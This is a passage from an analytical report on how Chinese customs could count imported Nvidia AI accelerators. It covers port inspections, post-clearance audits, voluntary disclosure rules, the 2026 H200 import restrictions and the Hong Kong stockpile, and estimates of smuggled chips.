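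The port inspections would have been useful for estimating the total number of accelerators entering China only if customs had chosen some shipments at random. Suppose officers open 500 of 10,000 shipments of computer parts at random and find hidden accelerators in five. They could then estimate that about 100 of the 10,000 contain some. If they open the 500 most suspicious shipments instead, they will probably find more accelerators, but they can't assume that the other shipments contain them at the same rate. A campaign to stop imports would normally concentrate on suspicious shipments, so any information that Beijing gained about the total was probably a by-product.

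### Whether the checks continued

No later report covers the port teams' work, so the best evidence of their effect is indirect. If the checks had cut off much of the supply of smuggled chips, Chinese grey-market prices should have risen soon afterwards.

Chinese prices for Nvidia servers don't seem to have risen much in 2025. In July, an eight-chip B200 server cost RMB 3 million to 3.5 million in China, 50% above the standard price, according to DIGITIMES. Late in the year, the newer B300 server cost about RMB 4 million, industry sources told Reuters in an April 2026 report carried by The Standard. That was about $570,000, only about 14% more than the US price of about $500,000. The two markups are not strictly comparable, because the servers differ and the B300 had only just gone on sale. Traders may also have had stock inside China that softened the effect of the port inspections for a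 few months. Still, a 14% markup does not suggest that buyers were struggling to find servers.

The sharp price increase came in 2026. By April, a B300 server cost about RMB 7 million ($1 million) in China, about 80% more than the $550,000 it cost in the US. Reuters' sources attributed the shortage to US enforcement, especially the March prosecution of a Supermicro co-founder. They also mentioned strong demand for computing power, but not the Chinese port checks.

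Prices also rose for servers with the A100, a chip from 2020, from about RMB 200,000 in late 2025 to as much as RMB 600,000, according to chip traders cited in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The article, which summarises a Financial Times report, attributes the increase to the US crackdown, smuggling investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia, and the Chinese customs freeze on H200s. Chinese border policy probably contributed in 2026, since the freeze may have raised prices by sending would-be H200 buyers to the grey market. The price figures give little sign that the autumn 2025 inspections contributed to the increase.

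Restricted chips also stayed on sale. C4ADS found 56 in university and research institute contracts dating from July 2025 to January 2026, a period that includes the reported checks. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. Wccftech reported that in May 2026 a third-party seller on JD, a large Chinese shopping site, openly listed the RTX 5090 and the RTX Pro 6000, two Nvidia cards that US rules bar from China. Some of these chips may have crossed the border before the checks began, so the contracts and the listing show that buyers could still find restricted hardware, but not that it was still getting past customs.

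Customs continued to block Nvidia products, though the later reports describe restrictions on particular models. It stopped the H200 in January 2026, and by November about 600,000 Nvidia chips were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 15 May it added the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that Nvidia had designed for China and that AI developers also used, to a list of banned goods. According to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*, the Financial Times based its report of that ban on a document and two people, which is stronger sourcing than it had for the October checks.

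The legal basis for the May ban is as obscure as that for the port checks. Customs had published no formal notice when The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* appeared shortly after the ban. Global Trade Alert's database entry, *Government reportedly restricts the import of Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 gaming chips*, lists the ban as in force but calls the instrument "unclear".

A list of banned models could also make customs declarations less reliable, because importers of a banned model have a reason to declare it as something else. Misdeclaring the goods might count as smuggling under Chinese law even if the importer pays all the tax, provided that an unpublished list qualifies as an import restriction.

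## The Tower Research investigation: checking old declarations against installed hardware

Customs officers can still catch a false declaration years after it gets past the port by comparing it with the installed machine. In the autumn of 2025, Chinese customs was reportedly doing this at the Shanghai Futures Exchange, in an investigation of Tower Research Capital, a high-frequency trading firm from New York. The equipment was for trading, and nobody has reported that it included Nvidia accelerators. But the case is the clearest public example of customs checking old declarations against advanced hardware already installed in a Chinese data centre, as officials would have to do to find accelerators declared under false names.

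### The hardware in the exchange's server room

The Financial Times first reported the investigation in early October 2025. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *New York firm faces China investigation over $17M advanced trading hardware smuggling*, customs was checking whether Tower had installed custom processors and network equipment that did not match its customs declaration. Customs had not seized the hardware, worth about $17 million, but had told Tower to leave it in the server room until the investigation ended. Tower faced possible fines and criminal charges.

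High-frequency traders place their computers beside the exchange's own because a shorter cable saves time. They use FPGAs (chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure) and ASICs (chips built for a single task), and some firms design their own network cards. A custom machine has no list price, and its case may look like any other server's. An officer who compared only the outside of such a machine, or of an AI server, with the declaration could easily find nothing wrong.

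The exchange reportedly lets only certified brokers connect directly to its servers. People familiar with the market told the newspaper that trading firms avoided this restriction by building their own servers and installing them under approved brokers' names, so the practice apparently went beyond Tower. The importer, the broker on the exchange's books and the firm using the machine could then be three different companies. Caixin's *In Depth* (2022) had reported that Jump Trading, a global trading firm, effectively controlled Yue Shen Industrial, a Shanghai company that often had the highest trading volumes in some contracts on the Dalian Commodity Exchange. Searching customs declarations for a foreign firm's name could miss everything that such a company imported.

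A week after its first story, the Financial Times described the Tower investigation as part of the new import controls. It also cited two people who said that some customs officials were looking for past false declarations of advanced semiconductors. The newspaper gave no source for the link between Tower and the wider campaign. Another plausible explanation is that Chinese regulators had been tightening the rules on high-frequency trading since a market sell-off in 2024. Tom's Hardware suggested that the exchange objected to hardware that gave one trader an advantage. *China to Squeeze HFTs out of Exchange Data Centers* (Chepkova, January 2026) reported that regulators were forcing high-frequency trading firms to remove their servers from exchange data centres.

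Customs could have had both reasons. But if market policy was the main reason, the case is weak evidence that officers were about to visit AI data centres. No charge or fine against Tower seems to have become public by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether its machines have left the exchange.

### How far back customs can look

Customs can check old imports through a post-clearance audit or a smuggling investigation. It is unclear which it used against Tower.

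Article 45 of the Customs Law, as amended in 2021, allows customs to audit a firm's books, import papers and goods for three years after releasing the goods. For bonded goods and goods imported tax-free, the three years start only when customs supervision ends. The State Council's regulations on customs audits require a team of at least two officers, who normally give written notice. They can copy accounts, question staff and enter the places where the firm works or stores goods. With a senior officer's approval, they can also seal or detain goods they suspect violate the rules.

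Suppose auditors visit a company that declared 200 "computer servers" in 2024. They could find the contract and payment that match the declaration, then ask to see the machines, which would reveal any that the company has sold or moved. They could also pick a machine in the server hall, read its model and serial number, and ask for the papers that show how it entered the country. This would reveal machines that nobody declared, or that somebody declared as something else.

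Firms must keep their declarations, contracts and other import papers for as long as customs can audit them. Accounting rules require firms to keep vouchers and ledgers for thirty years, so a firm may still have the purchase invoice long after the packing list with the serial numbers is gone.

Because of the three-year limit, ordinary audits can no longer cover many accelerators. In October 2025, auditors could go back to October 2022 and so could check every lawful import of the A800 and H800. By early December 2026, they could go back only to December 2023, about six weeks after Washington banned both chips. The H20s, which Nvidia launched in 2024, will start to pass the limit in 2027. Customs still has the electronic declarations for the older chips but can no longer compare them with the machines in an ordinary audit. A smuggling investigation can go back further, and China's Tariff Law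 sets no time limit on recovering tax from smugglers.

### What a false declaration can cost

An importer who underpays tax can be fined 30% to 200% of the unpaid amount, according to a note by the Chinese law firm Han Kun on the latest disclosure rules from China's General Administration of Customs. At 13% VAT and no duty, the tax on $17 million of equipment is about $2.2 million, or RMB 16 million. If Tower's importer had paid none of it, the fine could have been more than RMB 30 million. *Six Compliance Signals Reflected in Customs Administrative Penalties for High-value Cases*, a review by the law firm Zhong Lun, found 21 published customs penalties of at least RMB 300,000 between mid-March and mid-April 2026, totaling RMB 24.4 million.

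If customs found that the importer had deliberately evaded the tax, it could treat the case as smuggling and confiscate the hardware. A company that evades RMB 5 million or more in tax falls in the most serious criminal band, and the responsible staff can go to prison for ten years or more.

If the importer had instead given a false description but paid the full tax, the fine might have been no more than RMB 30,000. The declared value is therefore the most important fact in the case, but it is not public. The reported allegation of smuggling suggests that customs suspected the firm of not paying tax or of evading an import restriction, unless the newspaper was using the word loosely.

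### Rewards for reporting an error first

Customs offers leniency to firms that report their own mistakes. The Shanghai Municipal Government (2024) describes the policy as a way to reduce customs' costs and encourage firms to follow the rules. The General Administration of Customs (2019) originally limited the policy to errors that affected tax, and has since made it more generous.

On 10 September 2025, shortly before the reported port checks, China's customs agency (海关总署) published a new draft of its rules on voluntary disclosure of violations and allowed six days for comments. It adopted the final version at the end of the month as Announcement 194, which applies from 11 October 2025 to 30 June 2027, according to LexisNexis' *GAC Clarifies Matters Concerning the Handling of Voluntary Disclosure of Violations* (2025). The final version doubled the draft's main time limit.

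| Rules | No penalty for a tax error reported within | No penalty for a later report if | Errors that affect only statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3 months | The unpaid tax is at most 10% of the tax due, or RMB 500,000 | Not covered |
| October 2023 | 6 months | The report comes within 2 years and the unpaid tax is at most 30%, or RMB 1 million | No penalty, within limits on time and value |
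| September 2025 draft | 6 months | Same as 2023 | No penalty |
| Final version, from 11 October 2025 | 1 year | Same as 2023 | No penalty |

The new rules took effect the day after the Financial Times reported the port checks, probably by coincidence. The 2023 rules were due to expire on 10 October, and the drafters' explanation mentions foreign trade and law-abiding business but not chips.

How much an importer of accelerators gains by reporting a false declaration depends on what the declaration concealed. If a firm declared a server worth RMB 2 million at half its value, the unpaid VAT would be RMB 130,000, well under the RMB 1 million limit. The firm could report the error up to two years later, pay the tax and avoid a fine of up to RMB 260,000. It could also ask customs to waive the late-payment charge. If the firm had declared the right price but the wrong model, reporting the error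 would save it RMB 30,000 at most. It would also be revealing to the government that it owned an Nvidia server when regulators were discouraging Chinese companies from buying them, so few firms would think reporting worthwhile.

Deliberate smugglers have even less reason to come forward. Huld writes in *China's Customs Voluntary Disclosure System* that the exemption is for genuine errors, not intentional evasion, and that a firm must report before customs finds the problem. A trader who had put false labels on H200 boards therefore could not rely on it. A careless importer might use the exemption, especially after hearing that customs was auditing its competitors. It would do best to report everything at once, because a second report of the same kind of violation within twelve months earns no leniency under these rules.

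Firms that miss the limits can still get a smaller fine. Han Kun cites a Shenzhen company that imported scar treatments under a medical tariff code when they should have been classed as cosmetics. It had underpaid RMB 1.15 million. The normal minimum fine was about RMB 344,000, but customs fined the company RMB 172,000 because it had reported the error itself.

A company with a good customs rating may care more about its privileges, such as fewer inspections. Fines of up to RMB 1 million for self-reported errors do not count against a firm's rating. Announcement 194 also let the highest-rated firms keep their privileges during an investigation. But the General Administration of Customs' 2026 credit rules, which override the announcement where the two conflict, now allow customs to suspend a certified firm's privileges while it investigates, except in minor cases handled by a fast procedure.

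A firm that wants to correct a model name might still struggle to do so. Lawyers at Han Kun write that some local audit offices deal mainly with tax cases and have no established way of handling reports that affect neither tax nor licences, such as a server declared at the right price under the wrong model. The disclosure form also has no fields for models or serial numbers, so the firm would have to put the corrected details in a free-text explanation or an attachment, which someone would then have to read.

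### From one server room to a count

Customs would not have to visit every data centre to learn something about the national total. If it inspected a random sample of accelerators and checked how many had been honestly declared, it could estimate the rest:

$$N \approx D \times \frac{M}{m}$$

where $D$ is the number of honestly declared accelerators still in the country, $M$ the number that officers inspect and $m$ the number of those that match an accurate declaration. Biologists estimate the fish in a lake in much the same way. Suppose customs has honest declarations for 1.5 million accelerators. Officers inspect 20,000 and can match 16,000 of them. The estimate is about 1.9 million.

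The inspections would need few people. At eight chips to a server, 20,000 accelerators fill 2,500 servers. Two officers spending ten minutes on each would need about 52 working days, plus travel. Operators could speed this up by running Nvidia's management software, which lists the serial number of each data-centre board. Matching the machines to their papers would take much longer. Declarations don't list serial numbers, so officers would need packing lists or purchase records from the importer that do. Without those, they could only compare models and quantities.

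A complete list of sites would be harder to get. In Shanghai, customs had one room to examine, and the exchange controlled access to it. A large AI data centre is hard to hide because 1,000 servers with eight H100s each can draw about ten megawatts, but a single server needs about ten kilowatts and could sit in a university laboratory or a rented office. Officers might not get into military sites. Spare boards in a warehouse use no electricity and would not appear in an operator's software.

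If customs drew its sample from the addresses on import declarations, it would mostly visit firms that had declared their chips. In the example above, if accelerators without an honest declaration were half as likely as honestly declared ones to be at a listed site, the real total would be 2.25 million and the estimate would be 375,000 too low. Officers could not correct for this without knowing how many sites they had missed.

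Officers can also be misled during site visits, as they allegedly were by dummy servers in the Supermicro case. Owners in China would more likely want to hide real machines, and an audit that starts with written notice gives them time to move a few.

Resale makes the matching unreliable. A company might buy ten H100 servers from a dealer who had bought them from another dealer, who has since closed. An officer could count the eighty chips but might never find their import declaration. The papers may have been lost, so treating all the chips as smuggled would be wrong and would make $m$ too small and the estimate too high. The opposite error can occur when a dealer uses a genuine declaration for ten servers to cover thirty.

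The buyers in these chains may be outside the audit system, because the regulations mainly cover importers, customs agents and firms that handle bonded or tax-free goods. A hospital or start-up that bought a server inside China would have no import papers to keep. Customs could trace a machine through the seller's records, or open a smuggling investigation if it had grounds for suspicion, but neither would give it a general right to enter any building with an Nvidia server and count the chips.

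## The H200 chips held at the border in 2026

Audits can find accelerators only after they reach a data centre, but in 2026 Beijing began deciding which ones could enter the country. It blocked the H200 in January and later let in small batches for a few large companies, while several hundred thousand more piled up in Hong Kong. Companies that want permission to import the chip must give the government information that customs forms don't require or often lack, but those that can't get permission have a new reason to hide the chip's name.

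The H200 was the most powerful accelerator Nvidia could legally sell to China in 2026. It counts as one H100-equivalent, and Reuters puts its performance at about six times that of the H20.

### The instruction to customs agents

US President Donald Trump cleared H200 sales to China in December 2025. That month, Reuters' sources said Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of the chips at about $27,000 each, or $54 billion in total. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

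The US rule of 13 January 2026 made the orders even harder to fill. It limited China to half the number of chips sold to US customers, according to Reuters. If that cap counts only H200s, Nvidia would have had to sell four million of them in the US before it could send two million to China.

On the same day, Chinese officials called technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. That week, customs authorities also told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter China. Reuters attributed each claim to three people, two of whom were sources for both. One person said the wording was severe enough to be "basically a ban for now". The Information reported that the government would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as research with universities, and one of Reuters' sources also said officials were discussing such exemptions.

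According to the sources, the authorities gave no reason for the ban and did not say whether it was formal or temporary. Reuters could not determine whether it covered existing orders.

Trivium China's *Will China block H200 imports or not?* (2026) describes the instruction as an order to "Customs agents" to block H200s at the border, which could be read as meaning customs officers. In the Reuters account, customs authorities gave the instruction to customs agents, which are private firms that file declarations for importers. When an officer turns back a shipment, customs has at least the carrier's manifest and usually a declaration. But an agent who refuses a job files nothing, so if every agent a buyer asks refuses, customs might have no record of the attempted import.

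### From 400,000 approvals to a stockpile in Hong Kong

Beijing seemed to reverse its position within weeks. In late January, three people told Reuters that Beijing had approved a first batch of H200 imports during Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's visit to China. Two of them said the approvals covered more than 400,000 chips for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and that other companies were waiting for approval. Reuters' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say* says nobody knew what criteria Beijing was using.

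On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that "very few" shipments had been made under the H200 licences, and called the quantity trivial. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that his remarks covered mainland China and Hong Kong, and that Washington had approved around ten Chinese firms as buyers. Kessler's testimony is the strongest evidence on H200 deliveries in the first half of the year, because he spoke on the record and his department issues the licences.

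The Information reported in the same month that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training AI models. Beijing wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference, and total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips, less than half the number Reuters' sources had given in January for three companies alone. Officials may have cut the approvals, or the January figure may have reflected an agreement in principle that still required separate permission for each shipment.

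The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to two people cited by the Financial Times. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that the US had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 each. Three companies with that allowance could lawfully buy 300,000 in total, fewer than the 400,000 approved in January.

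Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest of their chips outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers. Regulators told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting there, two people told Reuters in a report carried by the Singapore news site AsiaOne. One person said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 over the previous few months. Beijing had still not approved imports in large volumes.

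| When reported | H200s | What the number counts | People behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | More than 2 million | Chinese orders | Not stated |
| Late January 2026 | More than 400,000 | Purchases that Beijing approved for three companies | Two |
| July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | Possible total of Beijing's approvals | Not stated |
| August 2026 | About 20,000 | Chips that ByteDance and Tencent had received | Two |
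| November 2026 | About 600,000 | Chips stored in Hong Kong | Two |
| November 2026 | About 10,000 each | Chips that several large companies had received | One |

Only the rows for chips received are direct evidence of the mainland's holdings. If "several" means four to six companies, including ByteDance and Tencent, about 40,000 to 60,000 H200s had entered the mainland with permission by November. At least ten times as many were in Hong Kong.

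The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony unless nearly all of them arrived after mid-July. That would mean more than 35,000 a week for sixteen weeks, worth about $16 billion in total. This is possible, since ten buyers could import 100,000 chips each under US licences and Nvidia had started the year with a large stock. The timing also fits the August report that regulators were allowing shipments to Hong Kong. But the figure comes from two unnamed people. Officials could check it against US export licences and Hong Kong import declarations.

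If the number is right, the stockpile is very large compared with China's lawful purchases. Epoch AI estimates that all the A800s, H800s and H20s sold to China come to about 375,000 H100-equivalents, while the chips in Hong Kong would total 600,000. Counting those chips as part of the mainland's holdings would be a bigger error than leaving out every H20.

Most of the chips are probably idle. Hong Kong cannot supply enough power for them, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At roughly ten kilowatts for each eight-chip server, 600,000 chips would draw about 750 megawatts before cooling, three-quarters of the output of a typical nuclear reactor. Companies could still run some of the chips in Hong Kong and use them remotely from the mainland.

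### How a company gets permission

China's ordinary legal procedure for restricting imports is set out in the State Council's regulations on the import and export of goods. The commerce ministry publishes a list of restricted goods, normally at least 21 days before a restriction takes effect, and importers then apply for a quota or a licence. The standard import licence lists the importer, the firm receiving the goods, the model, quantity, price, port and intended use, and customs checks the licence against the declaration.

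None of the press reports on the H200 cites a published list, order or application form. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) calls the permissions licenses, but they could equally be informal decisions that officials pass on in meetings. The Cyberspace Administration used unpublished guidance of that kind to discourage H20 purchases in 2025. If the H200 rules are also unpublished, there is no text for a refused company to appeal against or list for customs agents to consult.

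The reports support only a rough outline of the process. A company tells the government how many chips it wants and what it will use them for, and officials tell it whether they intend to approve the request. The company also needs a US licence for the same chips. When the chips reach the border, customs has to know whether the company may import that model and how much of its allowance remains. How the ministries pass that information to customs is not public. If they do it by telephone or in a letter for each batch, the approvals may not be searchable alongside the customs declarations.

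The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology probably has the main role in judging the applications. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) says the ministry asked companies for their purchasing plans for a different Nvidia product. The evidence for the H200 is thinner. Reuters asked the industry ministry, the commerce ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning body) for comment at different times in 2026, which suggests its reporters thought all three might be involved. None had replied when the articles appeared.

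Reuters had also reported that Beijing was discussing whether to make companies buy a quota of Chinese chips before they could import foreign ones. Under such a rule, a company applying to import 10,000 H200s would also have to list its purchases from Huawei or a Chinese rival. The government would then have a single record of the company's Chinese and foreign accelerator purchases, whereas customs records cover only imports.

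### The RTX Pro 5500 orders

The next test of the permission system is the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card with 84 gigabytes of memory that Nvidia unveiled in September 2026. It is weaker than the H200, but many more companies want it. The card complies with US export rules, and Chinese companies plan to use it mainly for inference.

Later that month, The Information cited two people as saying that China's technology ministry had asked companies how many of the cards they planned to buy and for what purpose. The ministry told some companies that it intended to approve the purchases, according to ChinaTechNews' *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

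ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then ordered more than three million cards at about $11,400 each, according to two people cited in Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders from all Chinese customers passed six million. Nvidia said it could not guarantee that it would fill them, and one source said buyers might get only 5% to 10% of what they ordered. Another said Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards for the whole world in 2027.

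It is still unknown whether customs will admit the cards. Reports up to early November describe orders and planned deliveries, but none describes customs clearing or refusing a card, and there had been almost none to clear. Stan (2026) wrote in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia had told customers to expect samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027.

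The ministry's reported intention is a good sign for the buyers, but hardly any H200s were delivered in the six months after the January approvals. Customs also banned another Nvidia graphics card, the RTX 5090D V2, in May. Approving the RTX Pro 5500 would be somewhat at odds with Beijing's wish to reserve inference for Chinese processors. A shortage of those processors may explain the exception, since Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip division all face manufacturing limits, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026).

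Even with permission, the first deliveries would be small. Radar Digital, summarising a Bloomberg report of 4 November, wrote that 1% of the six million cards, or about 60,000, were expected to be delivered within four months. One large buyer internally projected cumulative deliveries of up to 700,000 by the end of 2027. If the card scores below 4,800 on the US measure of computing performance, it can do at most about 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 30% of what an H100 does. The 700,000 cards would then add at most about 210,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's estimate for all the H20s.

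Nvidia did not confirm the delivery figures to Bloomberg. Its spokesperson criticised both the US export restrictions and China's limits on imports of US products, so the company evidently considered its access to the Chinese market unsettled.

### What an application adds to a customs record

If Beijing let ByteDance import 10,000 H200s for training and a server maker imported them in 1,250 servers, the customs declarations might show only the server maker's name and 1,250 machines, while the permission would name ByteDance, the chip model and the 10,000 chips. An official with both records could confirm that each server holds eight accelerators, see which company was supposed to get them, and notice if the importer tried to bring in another 500 servers on the same permission.

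Customs learns about a chip from the manifest at the earliest, usually days before it enters the country. A ministry that asks for purchasing plans in applications can know months ahead, and it also learns about demand that never becomes an import. For the RTX Pro 5500, officials could compare the six million cards companies ordered with the number each company told the ministry it needed. They could also ask applicants about chips they already had in Hong Kong, for which the mainland has no import declaration.

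The buyer's name is probably the most reliable of the three facts, because large companies apply in their own names and risk losing future approvals if they lie about who will get the chips. A small firm might still apply on behalf of someone else.

The approved quantity is only an upper limit on what arrives, and rationing gives buyers a reason to exaggerate their orders. A company that needs 50,000 RTX Pro 5500s and expects to receive 10% of its order may ask for 500,000. If it gives the ministry the same inflated number, the ministry will overestimate the company's demand tenfold, and anyone who estimates imports by adding up approvals instead of customs declarations will greatly overstate them.

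The stated use is the least reliable of the three, because it affects whether the company gets its chips. Once companies know that officials approve H200s for training, few will write "inference" on an application. A customs officer can't check the stated use, since the same server can train a model one week and run inference for users the next. Officials could later ask the company for its computing logs, but no report describes such a check.

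Permissions also cover only the companies that apply for them. A mainland university's procurement notice of 21 October lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The notice doesn't show how the cards entered the country. They might have come in under a research exemption, through a reseller that imported them before January, or without permission. The price, about $62,000 a card, is more than twice the $27,000 that large companies were due to pay Nvidia, which suggests that a reseller was involved.

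### Where the refused demand goes

Before January 2026, a trader could declare a smuggled H200 truthfully to Chinese customs and pay the VAT. Under the January instruction, customs refuses a truthfully declared H200 if the importer lacks permission. Anyone importing one without permission now has to declare it under a false name or avoid customs.

Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had entered outside the main approved channel, through intermediaries and indirect routes. They didn't say how many chips there were, where they came from or what the importers had declared. If the chips were licensed H200s from the Hong Kong stockpile and went to the company named on the US licence, importing them might have breached only Beijing's instruction. If a middleman sold them to someone else, the sale probably breached US controls as well.

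By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person cited by Reuters. At Nvidia's reported price of $27,000 per chip, the eight chips cost about 1.5 million yuan. After paying for the rest of the server, a trader could make perhaps 4 million yuan on a machine that a van can carry across the boundary from Hong Kong. EconoTimes points out that the 6 million yuan was a quote and does not confirm a sale.

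Beijing's refusal can't explain the whole price increase. The same person said that sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China regardless of Chinese customs policy. An eight-chip Blackwell server, the B300, cost about 4 million yuan in late 2025. If the October quote was for a similar machine, Blackwell prices rose fivefold while H200 prices tripled. US enforcement and the general shortage of computing power therefore probably caused much of the rise in both. Some of the demand for H200s also shifted to Chinese chips or to the orders for the RTX Pro 5500.

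Even a small indirect trade could have a large effect on the records. If 60,000 H200s entered with permission and another 20,000 came in under false names, a search of declarations by model would miss a quarter of the total. If Beijing had also admitted the 600,000 in Hong Kong, the same 20,000 hidden chips would be about 3% of the total, and there would probably be fewer of them, because buyers could have bought H200s legally for much less.

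A search for unusually high prices could still find some of the renamed chips, unless traders also understated their value, which risked prosecution for tax evasion. In 2025 a buyer could avoid that risk by declaring an H200 accurately and paying the VAT, but in 2026 a buyer who paid the VAT also needed permission or had to lie about the model to get the chip through customs.

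## What customs records could tell Beijing about national holdings

Chinese customs could count the country's accelerators with an accuracy that depends mostly on how each one entered. Most H20s arrived in 2024 and 2025 with truthful declarations, while an H200 that enters without permission in 2026 has a false declaration or none. The table compares the five ways accelerators enter the country.

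| How the chip enters | Declaration record | Published statistics | Physical inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal bulk purchase, such as the H20 before April 2025 | Model, quantity, price and importer; chips per server only if the importer lists the configuration | Value under a broad tariff code, by place of origin | Confirms the model and count |
| Approved import, such as the H200 in 2026 | The same details, which officials can compare with the permission | Same as a legal purchase | Confirms the model and count, and so whether the importer has kept to its allowance |
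| Truthfully declared smuggled chip, such as an H100 server bought through Malaysia | The real model, quantity and price, with no sign of the missing US licence | Same as a legal purchase | Confirms the declaration |
| Misdeclared import, such as an H200 board labelled as an adapter | A false name, model, value, quantity or origin, though the price may be true | The declared value, perhaps under the wrong code or origin | Reveals the real model if an officer opens the box and recognises the board |
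| Undeclared import, such as boards in a van | None | Nothing | Finds the chip only if officers stop the vehicle or later visit the data centre |

Chinese customs can count a smuggled H100 as easily as a lawful H20 if the importer declares it truthfully. The published statistics are a poor guide in all five cases, though they include the value of misdeclared chips if the importer gave the true price.

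Two Malaysian seizures in 2026 show what an inspection can find behind a vague description. In June, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" and worth S$16.7 million, or about S$232,000 each, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another batch of servers, whose papers listed them as electric components. Both shipments were bound for another destination in Asia. If a Chinese importer declared servers as components, they would move from a tariff line for computers to one for parts, where the published quantity is probably a weight.

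### Why dollars are a poor measure of computing capacity

An outsider who works from published statistics usually starts with value. Turning that into computing capacity requires a price and a model:

$$C = \frac{V}{p} \times k$$

where $C$ is the capacity in H100-equivalents, $V$ the value of the imports, $p$ the price of one chip and $k$ the number of H100s that the chip equals in 8-bit arithmetic. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of H20s. The same money would have bought very different amounts of capacity in other models.

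| What $18 billion buys | Price per chip | Chips | H100-equivalents | Combined memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $12,000 | 1.5 million | 220,000 | 6.0 million |
| H200 | $27,000 | 670,000 | 670,000 | 3.2 million |
| B300 | $39,500 | 460,000 | 1.1 million | 3.6 million |

An analyst who knew the value but not the model could misjudge the number of chips by a factor of three if they might be either H20s or H200s, and by a factor of five if they might also be B300s.

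The H20 row is the most reliable. ChinaTalk puts Chinese purchases at 1,495,352 H20s, or 223,658 H100-equivalents, which implies a price of almost exactly $12,000. That agreement confirms the arithmetic but not the inputs, because ChinaTalk took its numbers from Epoch AI. The conversion to H100-equivalents is reliable because it follows from the two chips' arithmetic speeds.

The H200 price is less reliable because it comes from unnamed sources who described what large Chinese buyers were due to pay Nvidia. At the price of about $62,000 in the university notice of October 2026, $18 billion would buy only 290,000 H200s, and the factor of three would shrink to 1.3. The B300 price is one-eighth of the $316,000 Taiwanese price of a server, so it includes a share of the cost of the server's processors, memory and power supplies. The B300 row also assumes that a B300 does about as much 8-bit arithmetic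 as a B200, which ChinaTalk counts as 2.5 H100s.

The last column compares memory speed, which limits how fast a chip can serve a few users at a time. By that measure, the same money buys almost twice as much capacity in H20s as in H200s. ChinaTalk writes that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for inference, despite its low score in H100-equivalents. An official estimating how many users China's chips could serve would need the model names even more than one interested in training, because the H100-equivalent total would wrongly favor the H200s.

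### How many chips came in against US rules

The most detailed public estimate of smuggling, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents of capacity were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two estimates of the same flow, one based on evidence of chips leaving lawful supply chains (diversion) and the other on evidence of chips on sale in China (resale).

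To estimate diversion, Epoch AI built a database of court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which cover the alleged diversion or disappearance of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two companies account for almost 90% of that capacity. The Supermicro case contributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed, the Singapore importer, about 111,000. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, and Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, so Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted.

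Epoch AI then lowers the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. In a rough version of the calculation, if three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, and 80% of the reporting is accurate, about 150,000 H100-equivalents remain. If investigators detect a quarter of all diversion, which is Epoch AI's middle assumption, the real total is about 600,000. Epoch AI's own model, which draws each input at random many times, has a median of 530,000.

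Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. The rough calculation gives 190,000 with 80% detection and 1.5 million with 10%, almost the same range as Epoch AI's 90% interval for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based the rate partly on estimates that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, not on a measurement of chip smuggling.

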